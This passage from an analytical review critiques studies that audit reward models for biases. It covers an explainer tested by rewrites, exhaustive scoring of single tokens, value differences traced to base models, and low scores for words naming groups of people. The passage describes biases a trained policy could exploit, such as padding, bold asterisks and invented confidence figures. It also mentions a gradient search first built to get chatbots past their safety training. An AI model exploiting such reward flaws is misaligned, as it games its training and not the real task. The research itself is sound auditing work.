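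$$\tau>|c|.$$

A behaviour with no effect has $\tau=0$ and can't satisfy this. If the rewriter's tidying raises both scores by 0.5 points, the behaviour passes the first test and fails the second. If the rewriter lowers both scores by 0.5 points, the behaviour fails the first and passes the second.

However, the tests also reject some real effects. With $\tau=0.3$ and $c=0.5$, adding the behaviour raises the score by 0.8 and removing it raises the score by 0.2, so the behaviour fails. Half the difference between the two changes, $(0.8-0.2)/2$, gives the correct value, 0.3. He and colleagues use only whether a behaviour passes, but an auditor could also report this estimate from the same four scores.

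Wang and colleagues test only adding an attribute, so their results include any uniform $c$ in full. Removing an attribute from responses that have it would have been a useful check, at least for the candidate attributes that already appeared in some unedited responses.

The argument holds only if $c$ is the same in both directions, and one of the printed examples shows how that can fail. A user asks why waves are always on land, and the behaviour under test is inviting the user to say which type of wave they mean. The lower-scoring response ends with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. When the rewriter replaces that question with the invitation, the score rises by 2.47 points. When it removes the invitation from the higher-scoring response, the score falls by only 0.31. The behaviour passes both tests, but much of the 2.47-point rise could come from removing the irrelevant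 question.

Another example tests the behaviour of answering directly before giving context. A user asks why cattle can fly. The weaker response is muddled about whether cattle have wings, and the rewriter adds a flat statement at the start that cattle can't fly. This raises the score by 2.73 points, but it also makes the response more correct, so the test doesn't separate the effect of directness from that of correctness.

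A behaviour can also pass by chance, because the threshold for passing is zero. If a behaviour has no effect and each rewording is equally likely to raise or lower the score, it will pass both tests a quarter of the time, assuming the two edits are independent. Requiring each change to exceed the typical effect of a neutral paraphrase would make a pass stronger evidence of a real effect.

### What the explainer learned

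With Qwen3-4B as the explainer, the share of behaviours that passed both tests rose from 32% after the first stage of training to 48% after the second, measured on 300 new pairs scored by FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. GPT-4o, the explainer's original teacher, reached 36%, and the baseline of contrastive explanations scored lower still. The second stage improved results for all nine combinations of three reward models and three explainers, by 5 to 16 percentage points. For one of those combinations, three training runs with different random seeds gave 43% to 44%, so the results don't seem to depend on the seed.

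The evaluation used GPT-5-mini as the rewriter instead of GPT-5.4-mini, so the explainer can't have succeeded just by learning what one rewriter does well. However, two models from the same company may rewrite text in similar ways.

After the second stage, the explainer improved mainly on the addition test, which 65% of its behaviours passed, up from 45%. The share of those that also passed the removal test barely changed, from about 72% to 74%. The initial 45% is strangely low, since an arbitrary edit should raise the score about half the time. Perhaps some behaviours counted as failures because the rewriter found nothing suitable to change.

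A separate measure supports this result. He and colleagues gave an LLM judge one behaviour and the two responses in random order, and asked which response should score higher if only that behaviour counted. The judge's answer matched the reward model's preference 74% of the time before the second stage and 92% after it. So the explainer became much better at describing a real difference between the responses, in the right direction. A good explanation needs to do this, but it isn't enough, because two responses can differ in many ways that don't affect the reward model's score.

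### From explanations to repairs

Most explanations describe reasonable preferences, such as one for breaking a solution into steps. To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept a behaviour only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. Human preferences serve the same purpose here as Claude does in Wang and colleagues' search. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining behaviours.

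For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected biases: padding, prestigious wording, repeating the user's details, drifting into related topics, more assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. He and colleagues illustrate the last one by adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, a figure with no basis in the prompt. This bias seems related to Skywork-V2-8B's preference for invented details. However, fifty pairs is a small sample, and a reward model can disagree with people about a pair for reasons unrelated to the behaviour the explainer names.

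He and colleagues then tried to train the biases away. They had GPT-4o add a suspected bias to the rejected response in a human-labelled comparison, and kept the result only if a second call to GPT-4o confirmed that the chosen response was still better and didn't have the bias. This left 528 to 811 comparisons per reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained a second copy of each reward model on the same total number of ordinary comparisons.

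The table gives accuracy in percent on two benchmarks of biased or manipulative responses, and on JudgeBench, which measures general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
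| RM-Mistral-7B | ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the control, which used only ordinary data, produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so a comparison with the untrained model would have made the contribution of the discovered biases look more than twice as large as it was. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data accounted for most of the gain in the two older reward models. For the Skywork model, the targeted data beat the control by less than half a point on either benchmark, which could easily be chance.

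Even the advantage over the control may not come from the biases the explainer found. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses, so the reward model could have learned to score GPT-4o's phrasing lower, as in the repair that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried. A better control would have GPT-4o paraphrase the rejected responses without adding any bias. If the reward models improved just as much, the discovered biases would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

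## Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Wang and colleagues' search can test only the attributes that a language model proposes, and it needs a rewriter to test them. Christian and colleagues instead ask a question that calls for a one-word answer, then score every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the answer. Their method doesn't need a list of suspected biases, and it has no rewriter that might unintentionally add headings or correct typos.

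The auditor still has to interpret the ranking, which is difficult because words like "love" and "freedom" differ in more than meaning.

### A complete ranking of one-word answers

The main prompt is "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The auditor submits each token in the vocabulary as the entire response, records the score and sorts the results. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Both include words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji, blank space and control tokens.

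Christian and colleagues did this for ten open-source reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of January 2025. Nine were in the top 20, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four are built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3.

The method stops at one token because the number of possible responses grows so fast. With Gemma's vocabulary, the number of two-token responses is

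$$256{,}000^2 \approx 66 \text{ billion}.$$

For one prompt and one reward model, a computer that scores 1,000 responses a second would take just over four minutes to score all the one-token responses, about two years for the two-token responses, and half a million years for the three-token responses.

Because the search scores every token in the vocabulary, it has no sampling error. It shows which single token scores highest and which scores lowest for that prompt and reward model. It doesn't explain these scores or show that a longer answer on the same theme would score well.

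A token's exact rank is also less informative than whether it falls near the top or bottom of the list. Near the bottom of one model's list, scores change in steps of a sixteenth of a point, probably because the model uses a low-precision number format. The 22 lowest tokens have only seven distinct scores among them, so their order is largely arbitrary.

An auditor could instead look at the probabilities that a chatbot assigns to the first token of its answer. Christian and colleagues tried this with Gemma models and found that words like "The" and "A" ranked high on many lists. This is partly because "The" is a likely start to a long answer, whereas the reward model scores it as a complete answer, which would be useless.

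### "Love" against "freedom"

Three of the ten reward models come from one developer, who publishes as Ray2333. Christian and colleagues look most closely at two of them, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B. The top of the Gemma model's list includes several forms of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as your own. The Llama model's list starts with three forms of "freedom", and "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" also rank high.

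Christian and colleagues describe the Llama model's list as a more individualistic and active picture of human value. That description fits "freedom" and "opportunity", but the list also contains "connection", "unity" and "loyalty".

The contrast also depends on spelling. Here are the Llama model's scores for the two words and the preference the Bradley-Terry formula gives for each gap.

| Spelling | "freedom" | "love" | Gap | Preference for "freedom" |
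|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower case | 3.359 | 2.281 | 1.08 | 75% |
| initial capital | 3.266 | 2.672 | 0.59 | 64% |

"LOVE" scored 3.250, 0.97 points more than "love". For this model, putting "love" in capitals raised the score almost as much as replacing it with "freedom". An auditor who compared only the best-scoring form of each word would get a gap of 0.11 points, or a 53% preference for "freedom". "FREEDOM" isn't among the model's 22 best tokens. Either it scored below 2.2, or it isn't a single token in Llama's vocabulary and the search couldn't score it.

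In like-for-like comparisons, "freedom" beats "love" in both rows, so the direction seems sound. But this pair of models isn't typical. Eight of the ten reward models ranked a form of "love" first, including four of the six built on Llama. The other exception, from Skywork, ranked "LIFE" first and "LOVE" second.

A ranking for one prompt could also be due to that prompt's exact wording. Christian, Thompson and colleagues later used 54 wordings in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) and found consistent differences between reward models with different base models.

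Some of the top answers are harder to interpret as values. Ray2333's third model, GRM-Llama3-8B, gave its second-highest score to a control token that marks the end of a text. Its top 20 also includes ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException", which are programming terms. Annotators compare sentences and paragraphs, so they will rarely have judged responses like these, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The percentages in the table above are also extrapolations, and nobody has checked them against people's choices between single words.

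### Harm words and code fragments

The two lists also differ at the bottom. The Gemma model gives its lowest scores to words for murder, rape and massacres, references to Hitler and the Nazis, and profanities and slurs. On the Llama model's list, 18 of the 22 lowest tokens are pieces of code, such as ".assertFalse" and ".insertBefore". Christian and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from training that emphasized harmlessness for the Gemma model and helpfulness for the Llama model.

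A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that the two vocabularies contain different tokens. A piece of code can rank last only if it is in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues also print the rankings for the tokens that both vocabularies contain. In those rankings, code and punctuation make up fewer than half of the Llama model's 20 lowest tokens, and most of the others are words for violence, illness or groups of people. The Gemma model's list still has harm words and no code, so the models still differ, but less than the full lists suggest.

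The training data don't clearly support the explanation either. Christian and colleagues (2026) say that the developer used the same preference data for both models, in which case the data can't have stressed harmlessness in one and helpfulness in the other. But the model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, leave some doubt. For the first of two training stages, the Gemma version's card lists a dataset mixture with "safe_pku" in its title, while the Llama version's card lists a dataset called "preference_700K". The two could still contain the same comparisons under different names.

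The contrast also fades with longer answers. When Christian and colleagues searched for the Gemma model's lowest-scoring responses of three or more tokens, they found mostly code.

### Best, worst and unsuitable

In all ten reward models, the scores have a positive skew, meaning that most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. The usual measure is

$$\text{skewness}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right],$$

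where $s$ is a token's score, $\mu$ the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution. For the ten models it ranges from 0.07, which is barely any skew, to 1.76. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" is about 7 standard deviations above the average and the lowest token only about 3 below it.

Christian and colleagues note that this shape may suit training, because a policy learns from differences among the best responses. But the skew probably reflects the vocabulary as much as the reward model. Nearly all tokens are very bad answers to the question, so even a perfect reward model would give most of them similar low scores and a few good answers much higher ones.

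To study how the question affects the scores, Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" thing and the "worst" thing. They took each word's emotional value from AFINN-111, a dictionary that rates words from −5 to 5. For each reward model, they fitted one straight line to the scores of positive words and another to the scores of negative words. A steeper line means the score depends more on how positive or negative a word is.

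When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the line was steeper for positive words than for negative words in eight of the ten models. When it asked for the best thing, this was true in nine. When it asked for the worst thing, the line was steeper for negative words on average, but only five models showed this individually.

They compare this to a framing effect in people. Suppose one holiday has great attractions and great drawbacks, and another is unremarkable in both respects. People tend to pick the first whether they are asked which to choose or which to cancel, because choosing directs their attention to the good features and cancelling directs it to the bad ones.

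The resemblance may be superficial, because a fair examiner could produce the same pattern without any bias. Marking answers for the greatest thing, the examiner might give "love" 10 points, "pizza" 6, and "sorrow" and "murder" 0, because neither answers the question. These marks vary among positive words and are flat among negative ones. For the worst thing, the same examiner would give "murder" 10, "sorrow" 6 and the other two 0, which reverses the pattern. The people choosing holidays are inconsistent because they both choose and cancel the same option, and the sentiment lines don't show that reward models do anything comparable.

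Christian and colleagues also suggest that asking annotators only for the better response may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. Naming the better of two responses also identifies the worse one, so the formula receives the same information whichever one annotators are asked for. The wording could matter only if annotators would judge some pairs differently when asked for the worse response. The holiday experiment suggests this is possible, but the token scores don't test it.

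In a plot of the two sets of scores, the tokens form a funnel. Many score low on both prompts, some score high on only one, and a few score high on both. The last group includes "sonder" and two evasive answers, "depends" and "impossible". If "worst" were simply the opposite of "best" for these models, a high score on one prompt would mean a low score on the other, and the tokens would lie along a falling line.

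If $b$ is a token's score as the best thing and $w$ its score as the worst thing, then $b-w$ indicates whether the reward model treats the token as good or bad, and $b+w$ indicates whether it treats the token as a suitable answer to either question. The arbitrary constant for each prompt shifts every token's score equally, so it doesn't affect the rankings. The token with the highest $b-w$ is a word like "joy" or "happiness" for most of the ten models, but "pizza" for GRM-Llama3-8B.

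### Words for groups of people

GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B both rank some ordinary words for people near the bottom as answers to "the greatest thing ever". The Gemma model's 22 lowest tokens include a common word for Black people, a dated and now offensive one, and slurs against gay people and people with intellectual disabilities. The Llama model's lowest tokens include "homosexual" and "homosexuals", which score lower than most of the code tokens.

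Low scores are worrying for neutral words but expected for slurs, which are bad answers to almost any question. Christian and colleagues suspect that these neutral words occur more often in the rejected responses of the training data, for example in hateful text, and that the reward model learned to score them low wherever they appear. Hate speech classifiers make a similar mistake when they flag harmless sentences that mention Muslims or mosques.

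For GRM-Gemma2-2B, 14 of the 20 shared tokens with the lowest totals $b+w$ are ordinary words for ethnic, national, religious or sexual groups. "Jews" has the lowest total. The list also includes words for Africans, Asians, Hispanics, Arabs and gay people, but also "Germans" and "whites". For GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the corresponding list includes "Jews", "Muslims" and "Mexicans" alongside "Republicans".

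A low total means the reward model also gives a low score to naming the group as the worst thing ever, which is what most people would want. So the model seems to treat group names as unsuitable answers to either question, rather than treating the groups as bad. On this evidence, "devaluation" is a misleading word for how the neutral terms are scored, at least in these two models.

Treating a group's name as unsuitable can still do harm. If low scores for these words carry over to ordinary sentences, training will teach a policy to avoid mentioning the groups, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure. Testing single tokens can't show whether the scores carry over. In the paired tests by Kumar and colleagues, models trained on Reddit data tended to score an answer higher when it began with "I am black" than when it began with "I am white", so a group word's effect in a sentence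 may not match the score it gets on its own.

The explanation based on rejected responses is also untested. An auditor with access to the preference data could test it by taking the comparisons in which only one response mentions a group and counting how often annotators rejected that response, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for lists and jargon.

### Do common words score higher?

Christian and colleagues next tested whether more common words scored higher for each model and prompt, using word frequencies for written and spoken English. Since positive words are more common than negative ones in English, they then repeated the test with sentiment held constant. The table shows how many of the ten reward models gave common words significantly higher scores.

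| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The paper presents this as a general tendency to overvalue frequent words and compares it to the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more after seeing them more often. The second column supports this interpretation for the "worst thing" prompt, but much less for the other two.

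Confounding by sentiment would produce this pattern. Common words are more often positive, which gives them an advantage when the question asks for something good and a disadvantage when it asks for something bad. The disadvantage hides part of any real frequency effect. Controlling for sentiment removes both the advantage and the disadvantage.

The counts may exaggerate the change. The second test can include only words with a sentiment rating, so it presumably uses fewer words and is less likely to find a significant effect in any model. Comparing effect sizes on the same set of words would be fairer than counting the models with significant effects.

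Even the result for the "worst thing" prompt doesn't show that frequency itself raises the score. Common words also tend to be shorter and to have broader meanings, and "war" or "death" may be a better answer than a rare word for a particular disease. Rare words can also score high, as "felicity" does, close behind "LOVE" on the Gemma model's list. Christian and colleagues think a bias toward common words may carry over from the base model to the reward model, and they call for more research.

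### A comparison with 1.8 million human choices

The rankings so far have no human benchmark, so they can't show which of the models' preferences people would reject. Christian and colleagues found one in EloEverything, a website that shows visitors pairs of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks which of the two they rank higher. The site ranks the items from these choices using the Elo system from chess. The data cover 7,530 items and 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users.

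The reward models scored each item as the answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Many items are phrases, such as "Freedom of the press", so this test isn't a search of the vocabulary.

The average Kendall's $\tau$ between a reward model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two reward models, it averaged 0.55. If we ignore ties, these averages mean that a reward model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models about 78%, compared with 50% by chance.

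Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, first. Here are some items that people ranked much higher than the models did, with ranks rounded.

| Item | Human rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
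| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue nature, life and technology, and suggest that learning from text alone may leave out what people know from experience. The first two rows are weak evidence for this, because rank 320 is still in the top 5% of the list and an item that people rank first can only move down. The results for electronics, sex and Black people are much harder to dismiss.

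The low score for "Black people" fits the low scores for group names in the token search, and people's choices here show that it isn't inevitable. But a website visitor who ranks "Black people" above "Sliced bread" is making a comparison, while the reward model scores "Black people" as a complete answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Scores for other group names under the same prompt would show whether the score for "Black people" is unusual.

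The same difference between tasks affects the 0.29. "Which do you rank higher?" could mean better, more important or more interesting, so the universe could rank high for its importance alone. The reward models also had no pictures. All ten models answered the same question from the same text, which made it easier for them to agree with each other than with people.

The users are not a representative sample either. They chose to spend time on a ranking website, and they made 144 choices each on average. Without data on individual users, we can't tell whether a few enthusiasts made most of the choices. Random error is less of a problem for a typical item. It appeared in about 480 pairings, so the standard error of its win rate is around 2 percentage points. But coverage is uneven, and the rapper Mac Miller appeared in only six pairings.

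Some of the reward models share training data, so they aren't independent of one another. The Hugging Face cards for GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3-8B (*GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft*) both list Skywork's preference data, and Skywork lists a version of it for one of its own Gemma models in the study. Reward models trained on unrelated data might show agreement below 0.55. Even models with training data in common order more than a fifth of the pairs differently, which strengthens the paper's warning that developers can't treat high-scoring reward models as interchangeable.

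Christian and colleagues also report that the models' rankings match people's more closely for the top 100 items ($\tau = 0.19$) than for the bottom 100 (0.08). They see this as further evidence that reward models distinguish among good things better than among bad ones. The gap is small for so few items. The $\tau$ between two random rankings of 100 items typically differs from zero by about 0.07, and since the ten models' rankings tend to be similar, averaging over them removes only part of that noise.

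### Longer answers by following the gradient

To search for longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers had developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. The method starts from an arbitrary response of fixed length, such as a row of x's, and improves it by swapping tokens.

Trying every swap would be slow, so the method estimates their effects first. A reward model represents each token as a list of numbers. Let $e_i$ be the list for the token now in position $i$ and $v$ the list for a possible replacement. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}R$ describes how the reward changes when the numbers in $e_i$ change slightly, and this gives the approximation

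$$R(\text{after the swap})-R(\text{before})\approx (v-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}R.$$

One backward pass through the network produces the gradients for all positions, so the method can estimate the effect of every swap with little compute. The estimates are rough because gradients are only accurate for small changes, and replacing a token is not a small change. The method therefore runs the reward model on a selection of promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. To find the lowest-scoring responses, it searches for swaps that reduce the reward instead.

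This audit uses the gradient from inside the reward model, so it is not black-box. The search is also not exhaustive. It can get stuck on a response that no single swap improves, and different starting strings led to different results.

All the printed results are for GRM-Gemma2-2B. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing in one word, the highest-scoring responses of two or three tokens combined "LOVE" or "LIFE" with asterisks, which many chatbots use to mark bold text. These responses scored above 9, while "LOVE" without asterisks scored 4.56. Bold formatting therefore added about 4.5 points, several times the gap between "freedom" and "love" in the Llama model. An auditor who wants to compare the meanings of two answers has to keep their formatting identical.

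For both the greatest thing and the worst thing, the lowest-scoring pair of tokens was a piece of code followed by "Jews", though the piece of code differed. This matches the single-token result, in which "Jews" had the lowest total score over the prompts asking for the best and worst things.

When the prompt omitted "in one word", the search found longer responses. One response to the question about the best thing ever scored 9.68, though it is a jumble that praises "authentic Love" and ends with "Cheers friend!" Responses that called the question subjective scored high for both the best and the worst thing. Strings of code scored lowest, at around −16 to −17.

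The themes match those of the single tokens, and Christian and colleagues (2026) call this preliminary evidence that the findings extend to longer text. The evidence comes from one reward model and a few searches, and the responses do not resemble ordinary answers. A policy that starts out writing fluent English is unlikely to produce them during training, especially since developers usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

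An auditor without access to gradients could crudely extend the token search by keeping the 100 best single tokens and trying every second token after each. Scoring the resulting 25.6 million responses would take about seven hours at 1,000 a second. This method would miss any response whose first token scores badly by itself, which may well include the ones that open with asterisks.

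## Tracing value differences to the base model

Of the two reward models from Ray2333, the one built on Gemma scored "love" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model causes such differences. They compared existing reward models, then examined the language models they were built on, and finally trained their own reward models.

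### From a ranking to two kinds of value

To compare more than two words, Christian and colleagues borrowed psychology's distinction between agency, the pursuit of individual goals (success, skill, freedom), and communion, relationships with other people (love, family, friendship). Psychologists call these the Big Two and have compiled a dictionary of words for each. Many entries are stems such as "win*", which Christian and colleagues completed by hand because an automatic search also returned "winter" and "wing".

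They used the same ten reward models as in the token search to score the nouns on this list (162 according to the appendix, 263 words according to the main text) as answers to 54 prompts. The 27 positive prompts combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The other 27 ask for the worst thing in the same ways. For each reward model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and the median rank of the communion words. Ranks can be compared across reward models that score on different scales.

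On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that gave agency words high scores regardless of the prompt would also rank them high as answers to a prompt about the worst thing ever.

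The same check weakens a second set of results, which Christian and colleagues got by repeating the test with a dictionary of moral words. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with which words a reward model accepts as answers than with what it treats as good.

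For agency and communion, the effect size was moderate, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words on average (3.67 versus 2.33), while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

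### Why 27% and 0.05 can both be right

Reward models from a leaderboard differ in much more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so size could explain some of the difference in values.

Two figures from these researchers seem to conflict on how much the base model matters. The 2026 paper attributes 27% of the variance in token rankings to the base model. The 2025 paper, which introduced the token search, reports a coefficient of 0.05 for the base model, compared with 0.69 for position on the RewardBench leaderboard.

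The 27% and the 0.05 come from different regressions. Both predict the correlation between the token rankings of each pair of reward models from what the two models have in common. The 27% appears to come from a regression with the base model as the only predictor. The 0.05 comes from one that also includes leaderboard position, and together those two predictors explain 80% of the variance. The 0.05 is a coefficient, not a share of variance, and it measures only what the base model adds after accounting for leaderboard position.

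Rank and base model overlap as predictors, so one adds little once the other is included. In the 2025 paper, the Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3, 5 and 31, and the Llama-based models ranked 10, 11, 12, 17, 19 and 20. Models with neighbouring ranks therefore nearly always shared a base model, and a regression can't reliably separate the effects of the two predictors.

The 2025 paper's measure of closeness in rank may add to the problem. The measure is 1/(1 + difference in rank), which equals 1 only when a model is compared with itself, because no two models share a rank. The measures for base model, developer and size also equal 1 for some pairs of different models. If the regression included each model's perfect correlation with itself, it would attribute those correlations to leaderboard position.

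Adjusting for leaderboard position is questionable anyway, because the base model can affect that position. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers trained many reward models in a controlled setup and found that the base model had an overwhelming effect on some scores. In maths, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored those built on Llama models ten times the size. If a base model changes both a reward model's values and its rank, holding rank fixed removes part of the effect the regression is supposed to measure. Neither the 27% nor the 0.05 is a causal effect.

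### The same difference before preference training

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they are built from should have it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the 54 prompts. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained versions, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, showed the same pattern.

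The key statistical test gave $F(1,208)=58.3$ for the instruction-tuned models and 43.2 for the pretrained ones, both far beyond chance. The 208 degrees of freedom are the 216 median ranks (54 prompts, two models and two kinds of word) minus eight group averages, so the test treats the prompts as the sample. It is good evidence that the difference would hold for other wordings of the question, but it can't show that other Gemma and Llama models differ in the same way.

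### A reward score from two language models

To compare more models, Christian and colleagues expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The idea comes from the mathematics of training a policy. Suppose a language model starts out giving answer $y$ the probability $p_1(y)$, and training looks for new probabilities $q(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\lambda\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_1(y)}.$$

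The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help, which means that $r(y)-\lambda\log(q(y)/p_1(y))$ must be the same for every answer. If we call the resulting probabilities $p_2$, this gives

$$p_2(y)=\frac{p_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_2(y)}{p_1(y)}+\lambda\log Z,$$

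where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. To rank answers by reward, we only need $\log(p_2/p_1)$.

The formula gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, even though Llama wasn't trained from Gemma, provided both models can produce the same tokens. This is called an implicit reward, and it describes how two language models differ. Because it uses the same kind of probabilities as the previous test, it isn't independent evidence for the difference.

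In practice, rare tokens distort the ranking. The table uses invented probabilities for four one-token answers, with Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2.

| Answer | Gemma, $p_1$ | Llama, $p_2$ | $\log(p_2/p_1)$ | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.468 |
| beauty | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.439 |
| a code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

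Llama is ten thousand times more likely than Gemma to answer with the code fragment, so the fragment's log ratio is more than four times that of "freedom". But neither model would ever answer with the fragment in practice. The vocabulary has many thousands of such tokens, and they would make up most of the top of the ranking.

Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

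$$\text{weighted score}=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\log\frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

For "freedom" that is $0.225\times2.08=0.468$, and for the code fragment it is practically zero. "Freedom" now comes first and "love" last.

They tested this weighted score and seven alternatives by training a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and comparing it with the original. The weighted score ranked all ten words at the top. One alternative did equally well, but the weighted score has the advantage that swapping the two models only reverses its ranking. However, the test favours scores weighted by probability, because the training had made the ten words very likely answers.

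With real models and the "greatest thing ever" prompt, comparing Llama 3.2 3B against Gemma 2 2B gave "Freedom" the highest score, 0.50, and "Love" the second lowest, −0.39, above only an asterisk token for bold text. Christian and colleagues then compared three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was among the two lowest tokens every time. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same ten models, but they show that the difference isn't limited to the first pair.

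The gap generally grew with model size, but this may be weaker evidence of a difference in values than it seems. Against the same Llama model, the score for "Freedom" was 0.50 with the smallest Gemma, 0.83 with the middle one and 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the score rises because the larger Gemma models assign "Freedom" a lower probability. If Llama answers "Freedom" 30% of the time, a fall in Gemma's probability from 1% to 0.01% raises the score from 0.53 to 1.20, although Gemma's answers hardly change. Larger models may simply put more probability on their most likely answer.

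The method also records only the first token of an answer. Llama's top 15 tokens against Gemma 2 2B include "Un", "Cur", "Har" and "Friend", which are probably the beginnings of longer words. "Friendship" and "harmony" would be communion answers, so Llama's list may lean less toward agency than "Freedom" at the top suggests. When Gemma opens with asterisks for bold text, the first token doesn't show which word follows.

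### Training on the same data

Christian and colleagues next trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. Comparing existing Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models can't show that the base model causes a difference between them, because the difference could also come from the developer, the data or the length of training. Here those factors are the same, so a difference between the finished reward models must come from the base model or from chance.

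The researchers trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons published by Skywork, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. Each run made two passes through its data. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on the saved versions.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stabilised without closing. Each model moved towards the other: the Gemma-based one ranked agency words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based one ranked "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. The Llama-based model's top tokens were "imagination" and "curiosity" early on, but "groot" and "LOVE" by the end, with ".SUCCESS" third.

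The amount of data affected the gap, but its source made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The gap stopped narrowing less than halfway through training, but one pass through the Skywork data takes about 4,800 steps, so most of the flat stretch was a second pass through comparisons the models had already learned from. The plateau is therefore consistent with the estimate, because it shows only that repeating comparisons didn't help and leaves open whether new ones would have.

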